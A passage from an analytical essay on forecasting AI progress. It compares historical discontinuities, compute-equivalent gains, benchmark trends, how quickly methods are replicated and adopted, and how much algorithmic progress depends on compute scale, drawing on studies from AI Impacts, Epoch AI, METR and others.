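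Discontinuities and changes in growth rate also tend to occur together. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the new materials of 1986 and 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after them. AlexNet also fits the pattern, although its jump was small.

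### How often jumps happen

AI Impacts found at least one large and robust discontinuity in 12 of its 38 trends (32 per cent). An average trend had about a 0.1 per cent chance of one each year. The researchers describe their figures as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in similar technologies, because they searched for jumps and took suggestions from the public.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias by starting with 50 technologies from a Wikipedia history that wasn't written with jumps in mind. After reading about each one, Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 12 of them big, and that 13 more might have had one. The share with a big discontinuity, 24 per cent, is surprisingly close to AI Impacts' figure, given that AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain discontinuities.

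The two standards differ, though. Sempere relied on judgment and didn't collect data. A member of the AI Impacts team replied that the two lists shared eight technologies. Sempere had rated seven of them as plausibly big discontinuities, but AI Impacts found only three when it measured them. Sempere guessed that about a third of the 12 big jumps would pass AI Impacts' test, or about 4 technologies in 50.

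Sempere's estimate of the yearly chance of a big jump is higher than AI Impacts'. Counting from 1750, or from the start of a technology if that was later, the first big jump took 88 years on average, or roughly 1 per cent a year. AI Impacts' figure is 0.2 per cent a year for trends that had a large, robust jump at some point. The figures differ partly because AI Impacts follows some of its trends over thousands of years in which very little happened. For AI, Sempere raised the chance of a large, robust discontinuity to about 30 per cent, but said this was based on forecasting experience, not a formal method.

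### Why a hundredfold saving can be a modest improvement

The compute-equivalent gains in the computing cases can be enormous. What they mean in practice depends on how much good extra computing power does, and Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured that in five fields. In each of them, performance rose in a straight line only when computing power grew exponentially:

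performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

Here b is the improvement from ten times as much computing power. It was 242 Elo points in chess, 246 Elo points in Go, a third of a degree in three-day weather forecasts, and 6.7 points on a 100-point scale in predictions of how proteins fold. At that rate, a weather program that made computers a thousand times more effective would improve the three-day forecast by only one degree.

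Chess programs improved by 37.6 points a year between 1957 and 2019, so a tenfold compute-equivalent gain equals about 6.4 years of progress and a hundredfold gain about 13. This roughly agrees with Hippke's backward test, in which Stockfish 8 needed 100 to 1,000 times less compute and was ten to fifteen years ahead of its time.

Oil companies gain more from computing, but their problem gets harder as the easy wells run out. Ten times as much computing raised BP's drilling success rate by 43 percentage points, while the rate fell by 14 points a year when computing was held fixed. A tenfold gain would therefore offset about three years of decline.

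Thompson and colleagues also conclude that computing power explains 49 to 94 per cent of the variation in performance, depending on the field, and 88 per cent in chess. I put less weight on those shares because programs and computers improved over the same years, which makes their effects hard to separate with this kind of statistical fit. When Hippke ran old chess programs on new machines, faster hardware accounted for only about a quarter to a half of the improvement.

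Measured the same way, the recent gains in AI look smaller. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* gives growth rates for budgets, chip prices and training methods that together amount to about a 14-fold gain each year. At that pace, the tenfold gain from reasoning models is worth about ten months of progress, and the transformer's three- to sevenfold gain in translation is worth five to nine months. In the 1960s, when computing power per dollar doubled every eighteen months or so, a hundredfold saving from the FFT was worth about ten years. The seismic laboratory's programs ran only three to ten times faster, which was worth two and a half to five years.

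These figures are rough, since a compute-equivalent gain can be much larger on one task than on another. They also don't capture whether a method makes something new possible. For example, Janine Connes could not have transformed her 512,000-point records with the older method, even with all the extra computing she could afford.

Grace's 2013 survey covered how smoothly algorithms improve in six areas: logic solvers, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, scheduling and planning problems, and machine learning. Most of the progress was incremental. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and Go programs gained about one stone (the unit of a handicap) a year for three decades. The largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for twenty years, while computing power grew ten-thousandfold.

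Progress was less smooth for individual problems and software versions. Logic solvers became 5 to 15 per cent faster a year overall, but over two years some problems became far faster to solve while others hardly changed. Some new versions of planning software brought more than five times as much progress as others. Averaging over many problems and several years smooths out these differences, so someone with one problem could see a jump even though the field's overall curve has none.

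Grace also observes that progress that slows on one measure always speeds up on some other. If the speed of a chess program keeps doubling, for example, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially while its Elo rating rises in a straight line. For translation, Grace thought the last few points of accuracy could matter far more than equal gains at lower accuracy, because going from 90 to 91 per cent makes a translator much more useful, while going from 30 to 31 changes little.

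### Progress after a pause

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023), Heninger looked for another kind of jump, "overhang" in the scale-up sense. If a law or a war stops work on a technology while its main input keeps improving, progress might speed up after the pause until it catches up with its old trend.

Heninger went through several hundred graphs, from AI Impacts' collection and a database of 135 technologies, looking for cases where a steady trend paused because of an outside cause and then grew faster to catch up. The post's short answer is that there are no such cases.

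The closest case was the land speed record. Apart from one record in 1947, it barely moved between 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work, and 1963. In the meantime, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could get the engines fairly easily only after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963. The record then rose extremely fast for two years before stopping again slightly short of the pre-war trend.

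The land speed record is quite a good example of convertible capacity, since somebody had to put an aircraft engine in a car. Heninger doubts that it is good evidence about important technologies, because the record had little economic or military value and someone might have built a jet car earlier if more people had cared about it. The size of the jump is also disputable. Yearly gains went from 1.8 miles an hour to 164, but AI Impacts found no discontinuity worth more than ten years of progress when it fitted a single line to all the records. When it split the records into several periods, it found four discontinuities, worth 12 to 25 years each.

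The other possible cases were weaker. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become cheaper to make, though Heninger couldn't find the production costs. Bans seldom end completely, and they can drive away the investors and experts a technology needs. If the banned industry is a main customer for its input, as AI is for advanced chips, a ban will also slow the input's development.

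None of this settles how large a jump a new method could produce. After a pause, people resume with the methods they had, and extra hardware can at most bring them back to the old trend. That limit doesn't apply to a new method, whose gain depends on how inefficient the old one was. The field also already has its staff and budgets in place when a new method arrives. Heninger treats fast growth under a new approach as a separate concern.

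Optical cables come closer to that situation. Their capacity stopped growing for a while because the next design needed three changes to work at once, whereas most earlier designs had needed only one. Once engineers had all three, capacity rose quickly, but only back to its old trend.

### Whether AI progress bent in 2024

Reasoning models are the most recent candidate for a jump, and METR's time horizon is one way to check. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time skilled people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

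According to Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the time horizon had been doubling about every 210 days. The doubling time was about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. Greenblatt had thought much larger reinforcement learning runs might cause a leap in 2025, perhaps to an eight-hour horizon by August, but he saw somewhat faster progress without "any very large jumps".

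Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more formally. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability, then checked how well each curve predicted later results left out of the fitting. On three of the four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast, which is Grace's pattern of a jump with a change of pace.

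The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no bend. Models get only five attempts at each task and no tools, conditions companies had not been training them for. But only about a year of the data predates reasoning models, so a bend would have been hard to detect. Epoch AI adds that the three measures that did bend are mostly about mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

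Lewis suspects that some of the bend comes from the tests. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that METR combined very short tasks with longer ones that separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. A model improving at a constant rate would then seem to speed up as it moved from the short tasks to the longer ones. Epoch AI's main index draws on many benchmarks, and many of those that appeared from 2024 on were reasoning tests of the kind the new models excel at. Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive. I think the tests are unlikely to explain the whole bend, because the companies also changed how they trained their models at the same time, but they may well make it look sharper than it was.

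Opinions also differ on how long the faster pace can last. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), a February paper, models capability as a base model multiplied by reasoning, and suggests that reasoning may soon level off, in which case exponential progress would need new breakthroughs to continue. Nine months later, there was no sign of levelling off at Anthropic. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

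### One set of results, several shapes

The same progress can look linear or exponential, depending on the measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a single scale of ability and finds that the best ones improved steadily, by about 0.55 units a year. It also converts this progress into time horizons, which doubled every five months.

Lewis gives an extreme example. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. Measured in minutes, the increase of 426 was larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, it was 1.3, or about six months of progress at 135 days per doubling. AI Impacts' method would give a spectacular discontinuity if progress is measured in minutes, and one of less than half a year if it is measured in doublings. Lewis concludes that nobody has a scale for AI on which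 one unit always means the same amount of improvement, so benchmarks can show which of two models is better but not by how much.

Ordinary test scores can also distort how progress looks. Suppose a model's ability rises by one unit every year, and its chance of getting a question right follows the usual S-shaped curve. If all the questions are equally hard, its scores over nine years might be 2, 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88, 95 and 98 per cent. Someone who looked only at the scores would see a slow start, a surge in the middle and then a slowdown, even though the model's ability rose at a constant rate.

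Famous mathematics problems are like a test with only extremely hard questions. In January 2026, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, put AI at about the level of contest problems. The newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge* considers that view out of date by May. In December, djbinder (2026) wrote in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI, or people relying heavily on it, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months. The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem of all, was solved on November 20.

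A graph of famous problems solved with AI would stay near zero until 2026 and then rise sharply. Because the earlier rate was close to zero, AI Impacts' method would convert the rise into a huge number of years of progress, but that number would mean very little.

Easier, more obscure problems were already moving from open to solved before the famous ones were solved. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website that lists the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them went from open to solved, or five or six a month, though mathematicians had settled some of those years earlier.

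Meanwhile, Epoch AI's index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, rose in small steps. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra. None of these scores stands out, although the models date from the same period as the wave of solved problems. The most likely explanation, as with the 1919 flight, is that ability at mathematics had been rising for years, from school exercises to contests to minor research problems, and in 2026 it passed the level needed to begin solving famous problems.

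Models haven't passed such a threshold in every kind of work. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks to its time horizon measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

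Epoch AI ran a similar check on its own office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met its standard for an employee. The number of models good enough to hire has therefore stayed at zero through every rise in the index so far. It will jump when the first model passes, even if that model is only two points better than the one before.

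## How fast the methods spread, and what set the pace

A new method can reach other laboratories within months (a short replication lag) but take decades to reach half of the people who could use it (a long adoption lag).

An adoption lag means little unless we know who the adopters are. Specialists can adopt a method as soon as they understand it. A company has to turn it into a product that works reliably at a price customers will pay, and the public then has to find a use for the product.

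### Seven methods side by side

| Method | Idea | Hardware good enough | First strong public result | Replication lag | Adoption lag, and who is counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFT | 19th century; in English by 1942 | about 1953 | 1965 | about zero | about 2 years (signal-processing specialists), 3–4 (other scientists) |
| LDPC codes | 1960 | late 1980s | 1962 | over 30 years | about 40 years to a television standard; half of users unknown |
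| RSA | 1973 in secret | late 1980s | 1977 | 2 years | 40 years (web pages loaded) |
| Elliptic-curve keys | 1985 | late 1980s | 1985 | zero | 28 years (web connections) |
| Deep learning on GPUs | by 1989 | about 2009 | 2012 | 1 year | under 2 years (ImageNet entries) |
| Transformers | 2014–2017 | about 2011 | 2017 | about 1 year | 8 years (US adults, through chatbots) |
| Reasoning models | by 2023 | 2023 | 2024 | 4 months | under 1% of ChatGPT users a day after nearly a year |

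Some of these entries are imprecise. Nobody counted the FFT's early users, so its adoption lag is an estimate. The transformer's replication lag is the time until OpenAI's first GPT, which used the design for a different task.

Six of the seven replication lags are two years or less. The exception is Gallager's LDPC codes, which few people in the 1960s had the computing power to run. In most of the six shorter cases, several groups were already working on the problem, and some had the method before the public result.

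The adoption lags range from about two years to forty, and all the short ones measure adoption by specialists. The shortest lag for the public is the transformer's, at eight years, or about two and a half if measured from the release of ChatGPT, the first product that most people could use.

The time from paper to product has shortened the most. RSA reached secure telephones after ten years and a popular browser after eighteen. Google put a transformer into its search engine 28 months after publishing the design, and the first reasoning model OpenAI made public was already a product.

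### Testing the causes

Publication alone did little to spread the methods. The key step of the FFT was in print in English for 23 years, and Gallager's codes for more than thirty, before many people used either. Secrecy didn't slow their spread much either. GCHQ kept its version of RSA secret but couldn't afford to use it anyway. OpenAI published o1's scores without the training recipe, yet DeepSeek matched them in four months. Rivals learned from the scores that the approach worked, which was probably more useful to them than most of the details.

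The RSA patent can't explain much of the forty-year lag, since encrypted pages didn't pass half until more than sixteen years after it expired.

Free code helped methods spread when people lacked code. Scientists could run the FFT from printed Fortran listings, and vision researchers could start from Caffe. But free software such as PGP never made encrypted email common, because senders also need keys they can trust.

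The wait for better machines explains about ten years of the delay in adopting RSA and about 25 years of the delay in adopting Gallager's codes. It doesn't explain why websites kept using RSA to agree on keys for 23 years after 1990, even though elliptic curves took less arithmetic. RSA already worked, so website owners gained little by switching.

Missing complements seem to explain the long lags best. The FFT spread when analog-to-digital converters were producing long records, RSA when shops opened on the web, and encrypted pages when certificates became free and easy to install. Deep learning needed a million labeled photographs. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Language models spread quickly because they used the existing internet, while electric cars have had to wait for charging stations. Regulatory approval can also be a complement,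 and genetically modified crops take an average of 16.5 years to get from discovery to approval.

Methods spread fastest to the public when one or a few companies could switch millions of users at once. Post-quantum key agreement reached half of Cloudflare's human visitors 14 months after it was standardized, and WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption for a billion people in one month. Reasoning models may be the clearest case. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that nearly a year after OpenAI released such models, less than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. Use rose sharply after August 2025, when GPT-5 began choosing for the user whether to think longer.

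Users didn't have to do anything for these switches to happen. A browser company can replace the cipher that protects a web page overnight, but it can't change how an accountant does the books.

Seven hand-picked cases can't show which cause set the pace when several arrived together. The two most recent methods had free code, suitable machines, a ready-made network and large companies to distribute them, all at the same time. Any claim about typical speeds would need a larger sample.

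### Two centuries of arrivals

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated when 15 technologies arrived in 166 countries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies arrived faster. This "adoption lag" ends when a technology first arrives in a country, not when half of the people there use it.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. The lag was 51 years for the telephone, 39 for cars, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. Across the whole sample, the lag fell by about 1.1 per cent with each later year of invention, so it halved roughly every 62 years.

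The shortest lags may be misleading. The 4G data end in 2023, fourteen years after the first commercial network, so a country that took twenty years couldn't appear in them. The data also count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. Fink and colleagues kept only the 57 per cent of their estimates that were both plausible and precise.

They also measured how intensively countries use a technology once they have it. Developing economies averaged about 53 per cent of the intensity of advanced ones, and among technologies invented before 1990, the gap was wider for the newer ones. So technologies arrived much faster over the two centuries, but heavy use did not keep pace. In the classic S-curve, the share of adopters rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that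 this pattern disappears once the amount of use is counted as well as the number of users.

ChatGPT is an extreme example of how quickly a technology can reach new countries. According to WIPO, it had users in virtually every country within days, while the telegraph and the car took about four decades to spread around the world.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's four stages

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such figures measure the wrong thing. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, and innovation is making products that use them. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which use grows, which may require new laws, habits and ways of organizing work. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in methods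 need not bring sudden effects.

Factories saw little gain in productivity from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, because replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved little by itself. The gains came when owners rebuilt factories around production lines, retrained workers and gave them more say over their work. Each of those changes required experiments that nobody could run in advance.

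The evidence from AI itself is strongest where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or insurance risk. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old, and none used transformers. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, often because the doctor suspected sepsis.

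Critics accept much of this but reject the conclusion. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, argues that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, that would not make it continuous with past technologies. The objection has force because the electricity example depends on people having to rearrange their work around a machine. An AI system that could do the rearranging, or take over a whole job as it stands, would face fewer of these delays. Current systems mostly do parts of jobs, so the surveys below can test the claim about today's AI but not about AI in general.

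### How much people use generative AI

Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 about generative AI every quarter since August 2024. In their series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, the share who use it rose from 44.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, passing half in the spring of 2025.

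A standard S-curve can be fitted to the two end points:

share of adults = 1/(1 + e^(−b(t − m)))

Here m is the date by which half of adults have adopted generative AI, and b is the speed of adoption. The fit gives b = 0.40 a year and puts m in early 2025, close to the actual date. The curve has 90 per cent of adults using generative AI by about 2030, but it also has 10 per cent using it in 2019, three years before ChatGPT existed. Adoption evidently began with a burst, when a free product became available to anyone with a computer, and then continued at a more ordinary pace. ChatGPT's user numbers look similar. It reached 100 million users in about two months and, Narayanan and Kapoor point out, apparently took another year to reach 200 million.

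Estimates of AI use today range from one in fifty to three in four, depending on what a survey counts. *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (Wham 2026), written for a trade association of technology companies, reports the highest figure. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* gives the quarterly survey's latest results, and *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) gives the Census Bureau's figure for firms.

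| What is counted (United States) | Share (%) | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who have ever used generative AI | 75 | 2026 | Wham |
| Adults aged 18–64 who use it | 60.8 | August 2026 | Harvard University |
| Workers who use it for their jobs | 40.5 | August 2026 | Harvard University |
| Firms that have adopted AI | about 18 | end of 2025 | Allen |
| Work hours spent using generative AI | 5.3 | August 2026 | Harvard University |
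| Work hours saved by using it | 2.1 | August 2026 | Harvard University |

The figure for firms is probably low because most firms are small, and small firms have been slower to start using AI. Use at work was lower in August than in the spring, when 45 per cent of workers used generative AI, for 6.3 per cent of all work hours. One quarter is too short a time to show that use has stopped growing.

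Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call the use of generative AI at work "widespread but shallow". According to their summary for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80 per cent of occupations, but at least half of the people who perform a task use AI for it in fewer than 3 per cent of tasks. Medical secretaries, who handle private records, use AI at a rate of 16.8 per cent, compared with the 61 per cent that a common forecasting method predicted. Almost half of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use it, about twice the predicted rate. People who have used AI for at least six months apply it to more of their tasks, so learning to use it takes time even when the software is free.

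The tracker also reports that generative AI reached about 44 per cent of workers in a third of the time personal computers took. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive and that hours of use matter more than whether someone uses the technology at all. They think generative AI may even have spread more slowly by that measure. Nobody seems to have comparable figures for hours of computer use in the 1980s, so the question is open.

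### What it has done to output

The time savings are workers' own estimates, from a survey that asks people who used generative AI in the past week how many more hours the same work would have taken without it. Workers used AI for 5.3 per cent of work hours and saved 2.1 per cent, or about 24 minutes for each hour of use. The saving rose from 1.6 per cent of all hours in 2024 to 2.2 per cent by the spring of 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. It would take more than twenty years to reach 10 per cent if it kept rising by the same amount each year, and about eight if it kept rising by the same percentage.

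Saving workers time doesn't necessarily raise output, since they can spend the saved minutes on something else. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 per cent of the firms used AI, the executives used it for only an hour and a half a week on average. Nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

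Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, found gains in labor productivity among the firms of nearly 750 corporate executives, with large differences between sectors. The two surveys' findings may be similar, because a saving of 2 per cent across a whole workforce is easy to miss in a firm whose sales change by more than that every year.

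Workers see more of an effect than executives do. EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains* (2026) reports that in a European Central Bank survey from June 2026, 56 per cent of euro-area workers who used AI said they completed more work. Users who didn't complete more work most often blamed the extra time they spent reviewing AI output. Review is another complement that faster models don't provide.

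### From the leading models to everyone else's

Replication in AI is now regular enough to measure continuously. Developers such as DeepSeek release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private. The replication lag is the time open-weight models take to match the private ones, after which anyone with suitable chips can use the method.

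Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several measurements. The research post *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports on the UK AI Security Institute's measurements of hacking ability.

| What was compared | Published | Months behind | Source |
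|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | October 2025 | about 3 | Epoch AI |
| General ability | May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Public benchmarks | undated | 4–6 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | undated | 8–10 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Hacking ability | August 2026 | 4–7 | Semafor |
| Hacking ability | October 2026 | 6–7 | Epoch AI |
| Furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | about 7 | Epoch AI |

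The four-month gap equaled 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The larger gap on private benchmarks suggests that some open models do well on public tests partly because their developers tuned them for those tests.

Good test scores can also come well before practical use. DeepSeek-R1 matched o1 on contest problems in four months, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They think two newer open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that have brought Anthropic most of its recent growth. If they are right, open models took much longer to catch up on paid work than on tests.

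Smaller models lag a little more. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier, according to a copy of its findings on the Longterm Wiki. Epoch AI warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

Followers can also shorten the lag by distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Nvidia, Microsoft and the s1 group all trained reasoning models this way. Distillation saves the follower much of the work of finding out what good reasoning looks like, but it doesn't supply the expensive base model.

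A follower also can't start copying a model's outputs until the leader lets someone use it, so keeping a model private for six months delays distillation by six months. The measured gaps also leave out that time, because they start at a closed model's release. No published figure separates the effect of distillation from the followers' other advantages, such as published methods, skilled staff and cheaper chips.

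### Which lag a forecast needs

The replication lag matters most for forecasting capability, because it indicates how long a leading company can expect to stay ahead and how soon a government should assume that many others will have the same ability. For AI, it is currently a few months to a year after release. The adoption lag is almost no help in estimating it, since DeepSeek could match o1 while hardly any ChatGPT users were using reasoning models.

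Forecasting economic effects requires knowing the adoption lag and, even more, the intensity of use. In 2026, 61.8 per cent of adults used generative AI, but it saved only about 2 per cent of working hours. Using the adoption rate to estimate its effect on output would therefore have overstated the effect by a factor of nearly thirty.

The replication lag matters more for effects that need very few users. AI companies are the first to use their own models, so a method that speeds up AI research can have that effect before anyone outside adopts it. Attacks on software also need few users. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. An attacker could do the same without any office changing how it works.

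## Whether better algorithms can be found while the hardware sits unused

A hardware overhang can build up only if algorithms lag behind hardware. That happens easily if researchers can think of better algorithms without powerful computers, because the key idea might come at any time, possibly after decades of hardware growth. An overhang is much less likely if researchers find better algorithms by testing them on powerful computers, or if the algorithms are useful only on such machines. New hardware would then lead to better algorithms within a few years, so little capacity would go unused for long.

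### Gains that depend on scale

In the example of alphabetizing names, merging sorted lists takes far fewer comparisons than counting. But if extra bookkeeping made each comparison in the merge take fifty times as long, merging would be slower than counting for a hundred names, though still faster for a thousand. Someone whose computer could handle only a hundred names would have no reason to switch to merging.

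*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts advances in language models by whether their benefit depends on the amount of compute used. Compute-independent advances save a similar share of the work at every scale, while compute-dependent ones help at large scale but do little or even cause harm at small scale.

Layer normalization, one of the transformer's ingredients, showed its benefit at small scale. In the 2016 experiments that introduced it, a small recurrent network needed only about 60 per cent of the usual training steps. The benefit of sparse attention grows with the length of the text. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, while sparse attention picks about √n of them in a text of n tokens. In a text of 100 tokens, that cuts the comparisons per token from a hundred to ten, and the model may miss something important. In a text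 of a million tokens, it cuts them by a factor of a thousand.

A little algebra shows how a gain can grow with the budget. A language model's prediction error, above a floor that no model can beat, typically falls as a power of the training compute C. Let it fall as C^(−p) with the old method and as C^(−q) with the new one. To match the new method's result at C, the old method needs compute proportional to C^(q/p), so

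compute-equivalent gain = constant × C^(q/p − 1)

If p and q are equal, the gain is the same at every compute budget. If q is 20 per cent larger than p, the gain rises 1.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. The compute-equivalent gain from such an advance depends on the budget, so any figure for it should include the budget.

### Re-running old advances on small machines

Sanderson and colleagues tested their classification by training copies of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million weights. They changed one thing at a time and counted the steps each version needed to match the unmodified model. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

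| Change | Gain at 50 million weights | Gain at 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| FlashAttention (same arithmetic, arranged to suit a GPU's memory) | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode how far apart tokens are) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

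The two compute-dependent changes hurt the smaller model and were nearly harmless in the larger one, as the classification predicts. But the gains from the supposedly compute-independent changes shrank with size, which it doesn't predict. The figures are also unreliable. In the larger model, sparse attention ended with a lower error than the unmodified model, which is hard to reconcile with a gain below 1. The tests covered only two model sizes, each trained for a twelfth of the usual number of steps, so they don't support firm conclusions.

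In vision, too, some modern methods help even a tiny network, as Karpathy showed by rebuilding the 1989 digit reader. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* notes that he also tried a miniature transformer with the same compute, and it did badly.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of the known progress can be reproduced at small scale. Anson Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small transformer one by one and found that most had improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the switch from older networks to transformers, multiplied to 21.7, but a model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for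 better data and a few other improvements brought the total to 76, which is 290 times smaller than the estimate by Ho and colleagues.

They then trained models with 1.6 million to 29 million weights, comparing transformers with LSTMs, the standard recurrent networks before 2017. Transformers needed about an eighth as much compute as LSTMs to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, a typical amount of training compute in 2023, gave a 352-fold gain. A second compute-dependent advance, a better rule for dividing growing compute between a bigger model and more text, added another factor of 3.7. Smaller improvements brought the total gain to 3,360-fold. The two compute-dependent advances made up 88 per cent of that total on a logarithmic scale.

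If this is right, large compute budgets created most of the measured progress by making two ideas more valuable. AlexNet's two graphics cards could have performed 10¹⁶ FLOPs in about an hour. At that scale, eleven years of better methods might give only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law gives in ten years.

The weak point is the extrapolation, because the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOPs, five orders of magnitude short of the 2023 budget. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* extends the comparison to 10²³ FLOPs and gets a total above 20,000, six times the figure that Gundlach and colleagues give for about an eighth of the compute. Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the gap, since people have spent years learning to train transformers well at large scale and almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs.

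Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the effect of better models from that of better data. They trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or about three hours on one H100. On a set of fairly easy tests, six years of better recipes improved efficiency 3.7-fold and six years of better text improved it 12-fold. The newest recipe and newest text together improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over the period. Ho's estimate of threefold a year would give a more than 700-fold improvement over the same period.

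Patel and Han think the recipes mattered in a way their test couldn't measure. Much of the work on models kept training stable or prevented memory from running out as runs grew. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of multi-query attention, which made long texts practical in 2019 although it performed slightly worse on short ones. Such an advance doesn't help someone whose machine is too small to run into the problem it solves.

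Better training text seems more like an idea that could be found without more hardware, since it helped even tiny models. Patel and Han suspect, but haven't tested, that it helps large models less because they have room to absorb mediocre text.

### What it takes to find an idea

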